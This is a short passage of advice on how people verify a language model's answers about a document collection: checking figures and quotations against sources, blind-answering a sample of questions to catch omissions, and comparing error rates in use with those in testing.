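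A person should check every figure and quotation against its source before anything is published or acted on. For interpretations, they should check whether the document makes the argument or only mentions the topic, and who in it is speaking. To find omissions, someone who knows the collection should answer a random sample of the questions, perhaps one in twenty, without seeing the model's answers, and then compare the two sets. The same sample shows whether the error rate in daily use still matches the rate in the test.
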